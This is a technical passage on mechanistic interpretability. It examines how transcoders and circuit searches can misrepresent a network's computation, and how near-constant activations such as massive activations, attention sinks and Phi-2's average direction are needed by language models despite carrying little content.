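The original layer has no step for recognising p. It works out each of the first three numbers separately, as it does for any other input. Memorising p reduces the transcoder's training penalty on active features, because p then activates one feature instead of three. The three ordinary features changed so that they no longer respond to p. An explanation of how the layer processes p, if based on the transcoder, would therefore omit three real steps and include one that the layer doesn't perform.

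The output is right on p, so the mistake shows only on other inputs. With the constants above, if the first three numbers are all 2, the true layer outputs 2 in each place, while the memorised feature alone contributes max(0, 6 − 2) = 4.

Such features appear only when both the repetition and the pressure to use few features are present. Olah varied each and found that their product determined whether the features appeared. A real model might itself have memorised a common passage of text, in which case a feature like this would be correct. Examining the feature alone can't establish whether the model did so.

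Olah's proposed remedy compares the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three places at p, the two tables are

| Change in | True layer: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Memorised feature: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the true layer, y₁ depends only on x₁. According to the memorised feature, it depends equally on x₂ and x₃. Olah adds a penalty for the difference to the transcoder's training:

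‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 here. Calculating whole Jacobians for a large model would be far too expensive, so in practice one multiplies both by a random list of numbers v and compares the results. On average, this gives the same answer up to a constant factor.

The penalty removed the memorised feature, although the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah presents this as a preliminary result and describes two limitations. A transcoder could lower the penalty by learning barely active features with large weights, which change its Jacobian while barely increasing the sparsity loss. And if a real layer spreads each feature over several neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian contains small unwanted side effects, so the transcoder should not match it exactly.

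In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made this comparison in real language models, using 13 publicly available transcoders. Many features were near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same read and write directions. In late layers these copies accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. They also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. The other features matched the model's Jacobian poorly and changed more when researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

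Some of those other features may be inventions like Olah's. However, a poor match is weak evidence of this, because Olah gave a reason not to expect a perfect one, and a feature that combines many neurons would be harder to match anyway. In a second, more direct experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction. The resulting model reproduced the original's predictions better than one built from transcoders, even though it reconstructed the activations less well. So some of what transcoders capture doesn't seem to matter for the model's behaviour.

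Neither experiment shows how closely a transcoder's features match the true ones in a language model, because an ordinary model's true features are unknown. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer model whose true features are known, using short children's stories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token. The MLP's output is therefore the sum of eight known directions, which is the form that transcoders and sparse autoencoders try to discover.

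They trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number of active features. The transcoder's error was only 1% of the variance, and the autoencoder's was 3.8%. They then matched each true direction with the closest learned one and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular directions. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder.

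A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so the transcoder copied the output almost perfectly with features that were often far from the real ones. The average weights every neuron equally, regardless of how often it is active, so much of the shortfall may come from neurons that rarely matter. Even so, Korznikov and colleagues gave the tools advantages that nobody has with an ordinary model, and a reconstruction error of 1% would normally count as success.

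### A two-step computation that turns into one step

A cross-layer transcoder has even more freedom, because its features can write directly to the outputs of later layers. Georg Lange and colleagues tested what follows from this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

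Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1),

g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1).

The second layer has one:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e = 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1 and h = 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1, while f and g are 0. The second layer gives i = 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the whole expression is true. Changing c to 1 makes both c and d true, so h falls to 0 and i = 1 − 1 = 0.

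Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the right values for both layers. The other four detected cases in which one of the XORs is false, and cancelled values that should not be there.

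| For a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 | Original network | Transcoder's version |
|---|---|---|
| first layer | separate neurons set e and h to 1 | one feature recognises the whole combination and sets e and h to 1 |
| second layer | a neuron adds e and h, subtracts 1 and sets i to 1 | no feature is active; the first-layer feature has already supplied i = 1 |
| i, if somebody sets e to 0 between the layers | 0 | 1 |

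In the original network, i depends on e and h, but in the transcoder's version all three come straight from the inputs. Changing e therefore does not affect i in the transcoder's version, as the last row shows. A researcher who drew a graph from the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network looks up its answer in one step. The researchers confirmed that the second step was necessary by cutting the connection between the layers, which stopped the network from working.

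Perfect reconstruction did not make this result inevitable. Lange and colleagues also trained ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, which reconstructed the outputs equally well. The second layer's transcoder learned a feature that read only e, f, g and h and was active only when the expression was true, like the original neuron.

The difference comes from the penalty on active features. For the input above, copying the original neurons takes three active features (for e, h and i), whereas the lookup takes one. Once a first-layer feature is active, using it to write to another layer costs little or nothing. Some versions of the penalty do take account of the lengths of the directions a feature writes, d₁ to d_N, but they treat these as one long list, with length

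√(‖d₁‖² + … + ‖d_N‖²).

If a feature writes a direction of length 1 to each of N layers, its penalty is √N, while separate features for each layer would have a total penalty of N. For two layers, that is about 1.41 instead of 2, so the shortcut of using one feature still has the lower penalty.

A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that learning one may be impossible in larger problems. With two XORs, the network needs four first-layer neurons, and the table needs four features for the true cases. With ten XORs, a network of the same design would need 20 first-layer neurons, but the table would need 1,024 features. A large model therefore can't be replaced by a single table, but this doesn't rule out shortcuts for common phrases or short sequences of steps.

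To look for the effect in real models, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, using the same text and similar settings. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers then traced how features in Gemma 2 2B contributed to its predictions on a few dozen prompts. Nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily across layers with separate transcoders. The GPT-2 comparison is more convincing because the Gemma comparison used transcoders trained by different teams, which may differ in other ways.

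They also compared the explanations of a single prediction. The MIT licence, a standard software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The separate transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with features for words about selling. In the cross-layer graph, early features for particular words mostly led directly to "sell", as if the model had memorised the text.

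The verb features seem to be real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 other prompts. Reversing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The researchers found nothing equivalent in the cross-layer graph. But they admit that without knowing how Gemma works, they can't be sure that the cross-layer account is wrong about this sentence.

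Readers raised several objections to the work online. One asked for inputs on which the original toy network and its replacement would give different answers, such as values other than 1 and −1. This reader thought an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. If one network multiplied by repeated addition and another by the method taught in schools, they would agree on every input, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other.

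Lange is right about what an explanation of the processing must capture. The reader's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but even that person may need to know the true steps to predict what happens when somebody changes the network, as the last row of the table shows.

Another reader argued that one layer could compute the whole expression, so it might not matter if the transcoder described it that way. Lange replied that the real network takes two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the network solved the task. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that the transcoder had missed one feature once. Lange answered that the training penalty encourages it to miss such features, and said the team was working on more examples. The GPT-2 results support this answer, although they show where the active features are and don't identify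 the missing steps.

The proposed fix is less certain. Lange and colleagues suggested adding up the lengths of a feature's directions separately for each layer, so that the penalty for N directions would be N. A third reader had already tried something similar on models from the Qwen 3 family and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The lengths may therefore matter less than the number of active features.

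### Circuits in transformers with few weights

Researchers can try to train a network that is easier to understand instead of building a better interpretability tool. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Nobody designed these models' algorithms, but each neuron has so few connections that a researcher can follow them individually.

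To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task almost perfectly with every other component frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and removing the circuit badly damaged that performance.

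One circuit selects a single or a double quotation mark to close quoted text. An early MLP layer computes one number that detects a quotation mark and another that shows which kind it is. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its kind. Gao and colleagues spent about a day studying each of three circuits by hand, and their work on one of them led to a surprising prediction. The model seemed to compute how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, which is good evidence that the circuit captured something the model really does.

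In 2026 another researcher repeated the work on three simple English tasks and found that this isn't always so. The main result mostly held up, since sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the researcher also extracted a circuit for a task the model had never learned, which was to replace the pronoun with "is" after male names and "when" after female names. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible version with "he" and "she". The search had in effect assembled a new mechanism from the model's parts.

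Circuits for the sensible tasks also differed from the original model. In the full model, one attention head focused on the name earlier in the sentence. One circuit left out everything that directs this attention, so the head gave equal weight to every word. The circuit still worked because, in the circuit, the head could copy only signals that were strong for names and almost zero for other words. In another circuit, a component that was active for male names in the full model was instead active for female names, with the opposite sign.

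A third test compared how the circuits generalised. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both people had the same gender, so it must have been doing more than choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 produced a circuit that met the required accuracy on the original sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender.

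Part of the explanation may be the final rescaling of activations, which divides them by their overall size. Suppose ten components each push the output towards the right word by 0.1, and the activations have an overall size of 10. The total push is 1 before division and 0.1 after it. A circuit that keeps only two of the components has a push of 0.2 before division. If the deletions also reduce the overall size to 1, the push remains 0.2 after division, twice as strong as in the full model. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and generalisation improved in one model but got worse in a smaller one.

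These results count only partly against Gao and colleagues. The researcher set deleted components to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. The tasks and models also differed from those Gao and colleagues used. The criticism applies to the search for small circuits and leaves open whether sparse training makes networks easier to understand. But the results show that a circuit can be small, readable and accurate while describing a computation that the full model doesn't perform.

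### What kind of stage went missing

Most of what these methods missed had content. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network meets both parts of the working definition, as do the numbers that Olah's layer computes separately for p. The sparse circuits that relied on the second person's gender left out information about the first person, which the full model must have used.

The two-step network is a different and more worrying case for anyone who hopes to explain a network by listing its contents. The transcoder reproduced e, f, g, h and i correctly on every input, so a list of what each number stands for could have been complete. But the transcoder misrepresented how the network computes i. It lost an operation in the weights, which no state describes, so extra labelling would not have recovered it. Interventions can reveal the error if somebody thinks to change e and look at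 i.

None of the studies demonstrated that a method had missed a contentless stage, but there are some candidates for such a stage, including the microprocessor's clock. Everything the chip does depends on the clock, which ticks in the same way whichever game is running. One could say that it represents the current phase of the cycle, but it carries no information about the numbers the chip is processing. Jonas and Kording's analysis did detect the clock, because it varies over time.

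The circuit for quotation marks contains a closer parallel to the toy model's third number. The attention head scores each word by multiplying its key by the query at the last word, and Gao and colleagues report that this query is always the same positive number. Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 3 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other words. The scores are then 6 and 0, and the standard exponential weighting gives the quotation mark 98% of the attention. With a query of 0, all ten words would get 10% each. The query carries no information about the text, but the circuit needs it. Gao and colleagues noticed it because they read the circuit by hand. If the query has the same value throughout the training data, their automatic search could delete it without affecting performance, just as ablation to the average misses the toy model's third number.

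The replication produced a less clear case. The researcher removed components one at a time, and many of those whose removal did the most damage were absent from the extracted circuits. They were often active on nearly every word and had no obvious meaning. The researcher suspected that they mainly keep other activations within their normal range, much as a constant would. But some caused damage even when the researcher replaced them with their averages, so those can't be strictly constant. Nobody knows whether they have unrecognised content.

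Clear cases are unsurprisingly rare in these experiments. To mark an analysis as right or wrong, researchers build systems out of parts they can name, such as "a XOR b" or "the hard feature", so most of the parts have content by design. Even so, these systems tend to include something without content. For example, the second layer of Lange and colleagues' network subtracts 1 from the sum of e, f, g and h. Without that subtraction, i would be 1 whenever just one of the XORs was true, and the network would compute OR instead of AND.

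## Activity in language models that hardly varies with the input but is needed for the output

Lange and colleagues' network subtracts a 1 that the researchers fixed by hand in its weights. Some trained language models contain something closer to a contentless stage. They recompute certain activations for every input and get almost the same values each time, yet they stop making sensible predictions if those activations are removed. The usual tools have trouble with such activations, for reasons that a small example shows.

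### A unit with a constant input

Consider a unit whose output is

max(0, x − 2r),

where x varies with the input and r is an activation that always equals 1. (Researchers call the function max(0, ·) a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.)

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| output with r set to zero | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| output with r set to its average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

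With r in place, the unit stays off until x exceeds 2. Without r, it comes on whenever x is above 0.

Like the toy model's third number, r never varies, so its mutual information with x is zero:

I(r; x) = H(r) − H(r | x) = 0 − 0 = 0.

Many analyses begin by centring the data, which means subtracting each activation's average. If the four values of x are equally common, they become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and r becomes 0 on every input. Applying the unit's weights to these centred numbers would predict outputs of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Centring changes the researcher's copy of the data and doesn't affect the network, but the copy no longer contains r's constant value, which keeps the unit off when x is 2.

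Comparing zero and mean ablation reveals r, because only zero ablation changes it. If zero ablation of an activation damages the output and mean ablation does not, the network needs the activation's usual level but not its variation. By contrast, either ablation of x leaves the unit off when x should be 3.

### Four activations in forty thousand

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and examined the residual stream at a middle layer. Of about 40,000 activations, at most four were far larger than the rest. The largest was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. The researchers called an activation "massive" if it exceeded 100 and was roughly a thousand times the median or more.

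In LLaMA2-7B, these activations always occupy the same two places in a token's list of numbers, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay almost unchanged until layer 30. Over 100 long texts, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 5.5% of its average. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the figure was about 1%. An ordinary activation in these models usually varies by more than its average.

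The researchers then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run normally. They measured average accuracy on five sets of questions and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token (lower is better).

| | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
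|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

This is the same pattern as the constant r. For comparison, Sun, Chen and colleagues set the same number of median-sized activations to zero and saw no loss of performance. That control is weaker than it looks, because changing an activation from 0.2 to 0 disturbs the network far less than changing one from 2,500 to 0, and any change as large as the second might have been just as harmful. The mean ablation avoids this problem, but it can show only that the variation is unnecessary.

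In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 17 models with massive activations. Setting these activations to their averages made almost no difference, but the effect of setting them to zero varied greatly between models.

| Perplexity on the same test text | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
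| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

The effect varies even between closely related models. In the Gemma 3 family, zero ablation raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in the 4-billion-parameter model but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models ablation would harm. So an activation can be huge and nearly constant without the output depending on it, at least while the rest of the network is intact. OPT's massive activations are therefore not stages in the sense used here, though those of LLaMA and Mistral still could be.

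### How a token turns into a constant

Before each attention step and each MLP, a LLaMA model divides a token's numbers by their root mean square, which keeps their overall magnitude constant. This normalisation explains much of the result. If a token had only four numbers and two were massive, the division would leave the other two close to zero.

| Token's numbers | After normalisation |
|---|---|
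| (2500, −1500, 0.2, −0.3) | (1.71, −1.03, 0.0001, −0.0002) |
| (2600, −1560, −0.4, 0.5) | (1.71, −1.03, −0.0003, 0.0003) |
| the first token with its massive activations set to zero: (0, 0, 0.2, −0.3) | (0, 0, 1.11, −1.66) |

The first two tokens differ in their last two numbers, but the next layer receives practically the same list for both. The massive activations are also 4% larger in the second token, but this makes no difference because only their ratio reaches the next layer. Setting the massive activations to zero makes later layers receive the small numbers, enlarged several thousand times, instead of a constant.

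In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found activity of this kind in trained models. The tokens that carry massive activations differ from one another before those activations appear, but afterwards their normalised vectors point in almost the same direction. They describe these nearly constant vectors as "implicit parameters" of the model.

They also traced where the massive activations come from. In the models they studied, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear calculation to it whatever the rest of the text contains, and this pushes its activations towards one particular direction. One or two early MLPs strongly amplify anything in that direction. Near the end of the network, one or more layers cancel the massive activations by adding values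 of about the same size and opposite sign. When the researchers put each token in a model's vocabulary in first position, over 98% developed massive activations in all seven models. The same tokens rarely did so elsewhere in a text, so massive activations depend mostly on a token's position and very little on its meaning.

### Attention that has to go somewhere

Every later layer computes a key and a value from this near-constant list. To see what a network might gain from a constant key and value, we need to look at how an attention head distributes its attention. The head gives each available token a score s and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

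weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. This is a problem when a head has useful information to move on only some inputs. For example, a head might have three tokens available, with values 0, 3 and 5, and should act only if the third is relevant.

| | Scores | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
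| nothing relevant, equal scores | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 each | 2.67 |
| nothing relevant, first token preferred | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.05 |
| third token relevant | 5, 0, 10 | 0.007, 0.00005, 0.993 | 4.97 |

If an attention head gives every token the same score, it adds the average of their values to the residual stream, even when no token is relevant. If the first token instead has a high score by default and a value near zero, the head adds almost nothing. It can still add another token's value when that token gets a higher score.

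*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that gets a large share of attention but contributes little information. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) adds that a sink's value varies much less than the values of other tokens.

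Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head which does nothing by attending to a sink needs the sink's value to be small. Suppose the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, no token's value is larger than V, and the head's output is no larger than δ. The other tokens together contribute at most εV. The sink itself can then contribute at most δ + εV, so its value can be no larger than

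(δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

With ε = 0.02, V = 5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.2.

The sink's value affects the model's output, as does its key. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and perplexity rose steadily. They found that the sink's value is small but tends to point away from the values of other tokens, which tend to point in a common direction. Even when a head attends mostly to the sink, many tiny weights on other tokens add up to an unwanted contribution in that direction, and the sink's value subtracts some of it. In the example above, the output was 0.05 when nothing was relevant. If the first token's value were −0.05 instead of 0, the output would be 0.004.

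This makes the sink a better candidate for a contentless stage, because a value that did nothing would not be a stage. Like r in the first example, the sink's value subtracts roughly the same amount each time, and the output is worse without it.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* that a massive activation is an intermediate result on the way to a "bias vector", a nearly fixed list of numbers that normalisation produces. In LLaMA-2-7B, the numbers in this list have a variance of about 0.0001 across texts, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. The key weights turn the list into a key unlike any other token's, the query weights make ordinary tokens' queries point towards that key, and the value weights reduce the list almost to zero.

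Attention in these models also rotates keys and queries by an amount that depends on their position, which could spoil the match between a query and the sink's key. Chen and colleagues found that the match relies mostly on pairs of numbers that rotate very slowly, so it survives over most distances, as one would expect if it has to work on every input.

In their most useful experiment, they set the massive activations to zero as they arose, then inserted stored keys and values for the sink tokens, averaged over 64 short texts, in the layers that followed. They also restored an average state near the end of the network. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on eight sets of questions stayed at 62.44%, and its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.48. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model they tested, lost 0.11 percentage points of accuracy. Mistral-7B lost about one point, so fixed vectors may not capture everything in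 that model. This experiment goes further than Sun, Chen and colleagues' mean ablation because it fixes what other tokens receive from the sink in many layers at once.

### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that sinks are unavoidable for at least one task, so they are not always just a by-product of training. In this task, each input begins with a marker that contains no information, and one later token, at a random position, is the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens up to that point except the marker, and it must output zero at every other position.

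The theorem concerns a single layer of softmax attention. It assumes at least four tokens, separate numbers that identify the marker, the trigger and the ordinary tokens, and contents drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η such that, if a model's error is at most η on every input, then with probability at least 1 − δ every position except the trigger gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to the marker.

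The proof supposes that a model puts a noticeable share of its attention on ordinary tokens at some position where it should output zero. The model can still output zero there only if the value weights shrink many of those tokens to almost zero. The proof then takes two such tokens, z and z′, whose contents differ clearly in one number, and puts each in a three-token text between the marker and the trigger. The two correct averages differ by ½(z − z′). But the values of z and z′ are both almost zero, and the trigger's value is the same in both texts. Changing the share of attention on the trigger can only move the output along one direction. If we choose z and z′ so that their difference doesn't lie along that direction, the model must get at least one of the averages wrong.

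A head that uses ReLU attention can avoid the problem. Its weights are max(0, score), divided by the number of available tokens other than the marker. These weights need not add up to 1, so they can all be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task exactly and never attends to the marker at positions other than the trigger. Results from trained models matched the theory. On texts of 16 tokens, softmax models developed strong sinks, and ReLU models solved the task about as well without them.

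For models with several layers, the theorems guarantee only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In one trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, a head in the last layer had no sink although other heads did. The theorems also cover only attention layers without MLPs, and the task is artificial. However, Ran-Milo points to heads in real models that behave similarly. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code, but on Wikipedia text it attends to the first token.

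The proof gives a reason why a constant can be necessary without representing anything in the text. The head's attention has to go somewhere, and a token with informative content would be a bad place for it. This doesn't mean that every transformer needs such a constant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models of LLaMA's design from scratch with a gate that could scale down each head's output depending on the current token. Attention sinks disappeared, and perplexity hardly changed. This fits the theorem, because the gate gives the head another way to suppress its output.

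### The average direction in Phi-2

Massive activations occur at a few tokens, but Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied a component that is present at nearly every token. A model's activations do not average to zero over a large body of text. They share a common direction, which researchers often subtract before analysis. Tuomi asked whether Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, uses this direction.

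An MLP neuron receives w·x + b, where x is the token's normalised list, w the neuron's weights and b its own fixed bias. Its average input is exactly

w·x̄ + b,

where x̄ is the average of x. At layer 10, the median of w·x̄ was −1.23 and the median of b was −0.02. The first term was the larger for more than 99.9% of neurons. Most neurons in Phi-2 are off most of the time, and what holds them down is mainly the average direction, even though each has a bias that could do the job.

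This result is almost guaranteed, because if the neurons are usually off and their biases are tiny, the average input has to be what makes their total input negative. Tuomi acknowledges a similar problem with the correlation of about 0.95 between a neuron's average input and how often it is on. A neuron with a higher average input will naturally be above zero more often, and randomly reassigning the averages among neurons still gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. The evidence that the network depends on this direction comes from interventions.

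Tuomi multiplied the part of the residual stream that lies along the average direction by a factor α. With m as that direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

x′ = x + (α − 1)(x·m)m.

Setting α to 0 removes the component, as in amnesic probing, and setting α to 2 doubles it. Tuomi then counted how often a neuron's activation exceeded 0.5, which normally happens about 1% of the time at layer 10. The last column below shows how much the next-token probabilities changed, measured as KL divergence, which is 0 if they stay the same.

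| Change at layer 10 | Change in how often neurons exceed 0.5 | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| component removed | +8.6 percentage points | 0.519 |
| halved | +2.3 | 0.040 |
| increased by half | −0.7 | 0.018 |
| doubled | −0.9 | 0.060 |
| same amount removed along a random direction | +0.15 | 0.022 |

Removal made neurons fire strongly about nine times as often. Changing the state by the same amount in a random direction provides the control missing from the work on massive activations. In an untrained copy of the network, none of these changes had much effect on how often neurons fired. Removal still changed the copy's predictions by 0.32 to 0.38, depending on the layer, but the copy's average activation was also 8 to 10 times as large as the trained network's.

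Removing a component also reduces the list's overall magnitude, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains, which might by itself switch neurons on. Tuomi therefore moved the component onto a different direction instead of deleting it, which keeps the magnitude about the same. With a random direction, firing rose by 7.8 percentage points, nearly as much as with removal. It rose by only 0.3 points with the average direction from layer 18, which is almost the same as layer 10's, so the neurons respond to this particular direction.

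All these interventions put the network in states that it may never reach by itself, so Tuomi also found an input that has a similar effect without any edits to the activations. When a text consists of one token repeated over and over, normalisation divides the activations by a much larger number than usual. At layer 24, the component along the average direction fell from 7.1 to 1.0, and a typical neuron went from being on at 8.7% of positions to 79%. Such a text is unusual too, but even random sequences of just four different tokens avoided the failure and kept normalisation at its usual level.

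When Tuomi removed the component only at layer 6, later layers gradually added it back. Removing it at every measured layer from layer 6 on changed the predictions about eight times as much as removing it at layer 10 alone.

The same arithmetic holds in six other models from five families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, though the strength of the effect varies. It fails in the two OPT models that Tuomi examined, where a fixed bias in the normalisation step cancels the average direction almost exactly. When Tuomi repeated the scaling experiment on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the average direction increased the share of time neurons were on by more than 30 percentage points in both models, compared with 0.01 points for a random direction. The test with replaced directions covers only one layer of Phi-2.

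Tuomi scaled the component along the average direction, moved it and added noise to it, but did not hold it at its average. The component varies by about 12% of its usual size from token to token. Phi-2 needs the component's usual level, but it is less clear whether the model also uses this natural variation. The noise experiment gives some reason for caution about assuming it doesn't, since noise along this direction did 8 to 42 times as much damage as equally strong noise along a random one.

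### Parameters in disguise

Someone might object that these constants are really parameters, and so not stages of processing. In the first example, r is always 1, so max(0, x − 2r) could be max(0, x − 2), where the 2 is a fixed number in the weights. Several experiments support this view. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key k′ and value v′ in each head, which every token could attend to:

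softmax(Q[K, k′]ᵀ / √d) [V, v′].

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of the ordinary tokens, and d is the length of a key. The new model performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found that this remedy doesn't work in every design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed most of the massive activation by changing how the network normalises instead. In one version the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity and the prevalence of sinks stayed about the same. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also suppresses massive activations while keeping sinks, and argues that the activations mainly help keep training stable.

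These results show that networks can do without such activations if they have another way of doing the same job, but not that a network which has the activations can do without them. It also matters whether a network uses an activation or a parameter, because a repeated token can weaken Phi-2's average direction, but no input can alter a weight. Models also differ in how much of the component they have to compute afresh from each text. Tuomi found that fixed biases supply 41–47% of it in Phi-2 and none of it in the three models without such biases. Training doesn't always lead a network to use a parameter, even where one is available. In Pythia-410M, the neurons' own biases start at zero and stay tiny throughout training, while the push from the average direction grows.

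The objection matters less to whether an explanation is complete than it may seem to. Even if we call r a parameter, a list of what the network's activations represent would still omit r, and without r nobody can explain why the unit is off when x is 2. The list would then be missing operations in the weights instead of constant states.

### What a sink might signal

Another objection is that a sink does have content, perhaps "no update needed". The attention weight on the sink does represent something by the working definition. In the three-token example, the weight on the first token was 0.987 when nothing was relevant and 0.007 when the third token was. A probe could detect a relevant token from this weight, and changing the weight would make the head behave as if such a token were present or absent. But the sink's key and value were the same in both cases. The content belongs to the comparison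 between the query and all the keys, and that comparison needs a constant key to work.

The position of a massive activation is also informative. In LLaMA2-13B, two activations are massive at the first token and nowhere else, so a probe given tokens from all positions could easily pick out the first. But removing them makes the model lose nearly all ability to predict, which we would not expect if they only represented the start of the text. In that case, the model might treat the text as if it had begun earlier. In some models, the position also depends on what the text contains. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in the reasoning text of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that behave normally up to layer 22 and then turn into sinks. A researcher who replaced these tokens' keys and values with stored ones would still need to explain how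 the network selects the tokens.

Some sinks carry more than this. Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks with similar attention patterns in models that process images. In one group, the sinks' values were less than a fifth of the usual size. Replacing them with zero or with another sink's value made little difference, but replacing them with an ordinary token's value was disruptive. In the other group, the values were of normal size and added a shared contribution to many parts of the image. They also showed on a small artificial task that a sink of the second kind can collect information about one token and distribute it to all the others. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis that found structured, global information in the sinks of models that handle both images and text.

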